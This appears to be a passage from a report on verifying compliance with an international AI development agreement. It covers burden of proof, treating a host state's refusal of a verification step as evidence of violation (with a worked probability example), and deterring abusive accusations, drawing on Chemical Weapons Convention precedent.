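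Existing rules place much of the burden on the accused state. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires it to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance, though it may protect unrelated secrets and offer other evidence instead. Under the draft AI agreement, the parties would assume that any unauthorised development beyond the agreement's limits aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation.

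A host's refusal to allow a verification step is stronger evidence of a violation when the step would expose fewer of the host's secrets, because innocent hosts have less reason to refuse. In a hypothetical case, an alarm has raised the probability of a violation to 25%, and 90% of guilty hosts would refuse the next step. If that step would expose valuable secrets, 20% of innocent hosts might refuse it too, and a refusal would raise the probability to 60%. If the step would reveal so little that only 2% of innocent hosts would refuse, a refusal would raise the probability to 94%.

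A treaty could divide the burden between the verifier and the host, though this is again an inference and not a published proposal. The verifier would first have to show that failed checks or unverified chip-hours had exceeded the threshold for missing work. Both sides would already have the records, so the verifier would not need to reveal any intelligence. The host would then have to accept at least one of several agreed steps, such as a replay in a neutral facility. If it refused them all, it would be in breach of the procedure, regardless of what it had trained.

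Accusers would also need a reason to show restraint. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if a state abuses its right to request a challenge inspection, the Executive Council can consider making that state pay part of the cost.
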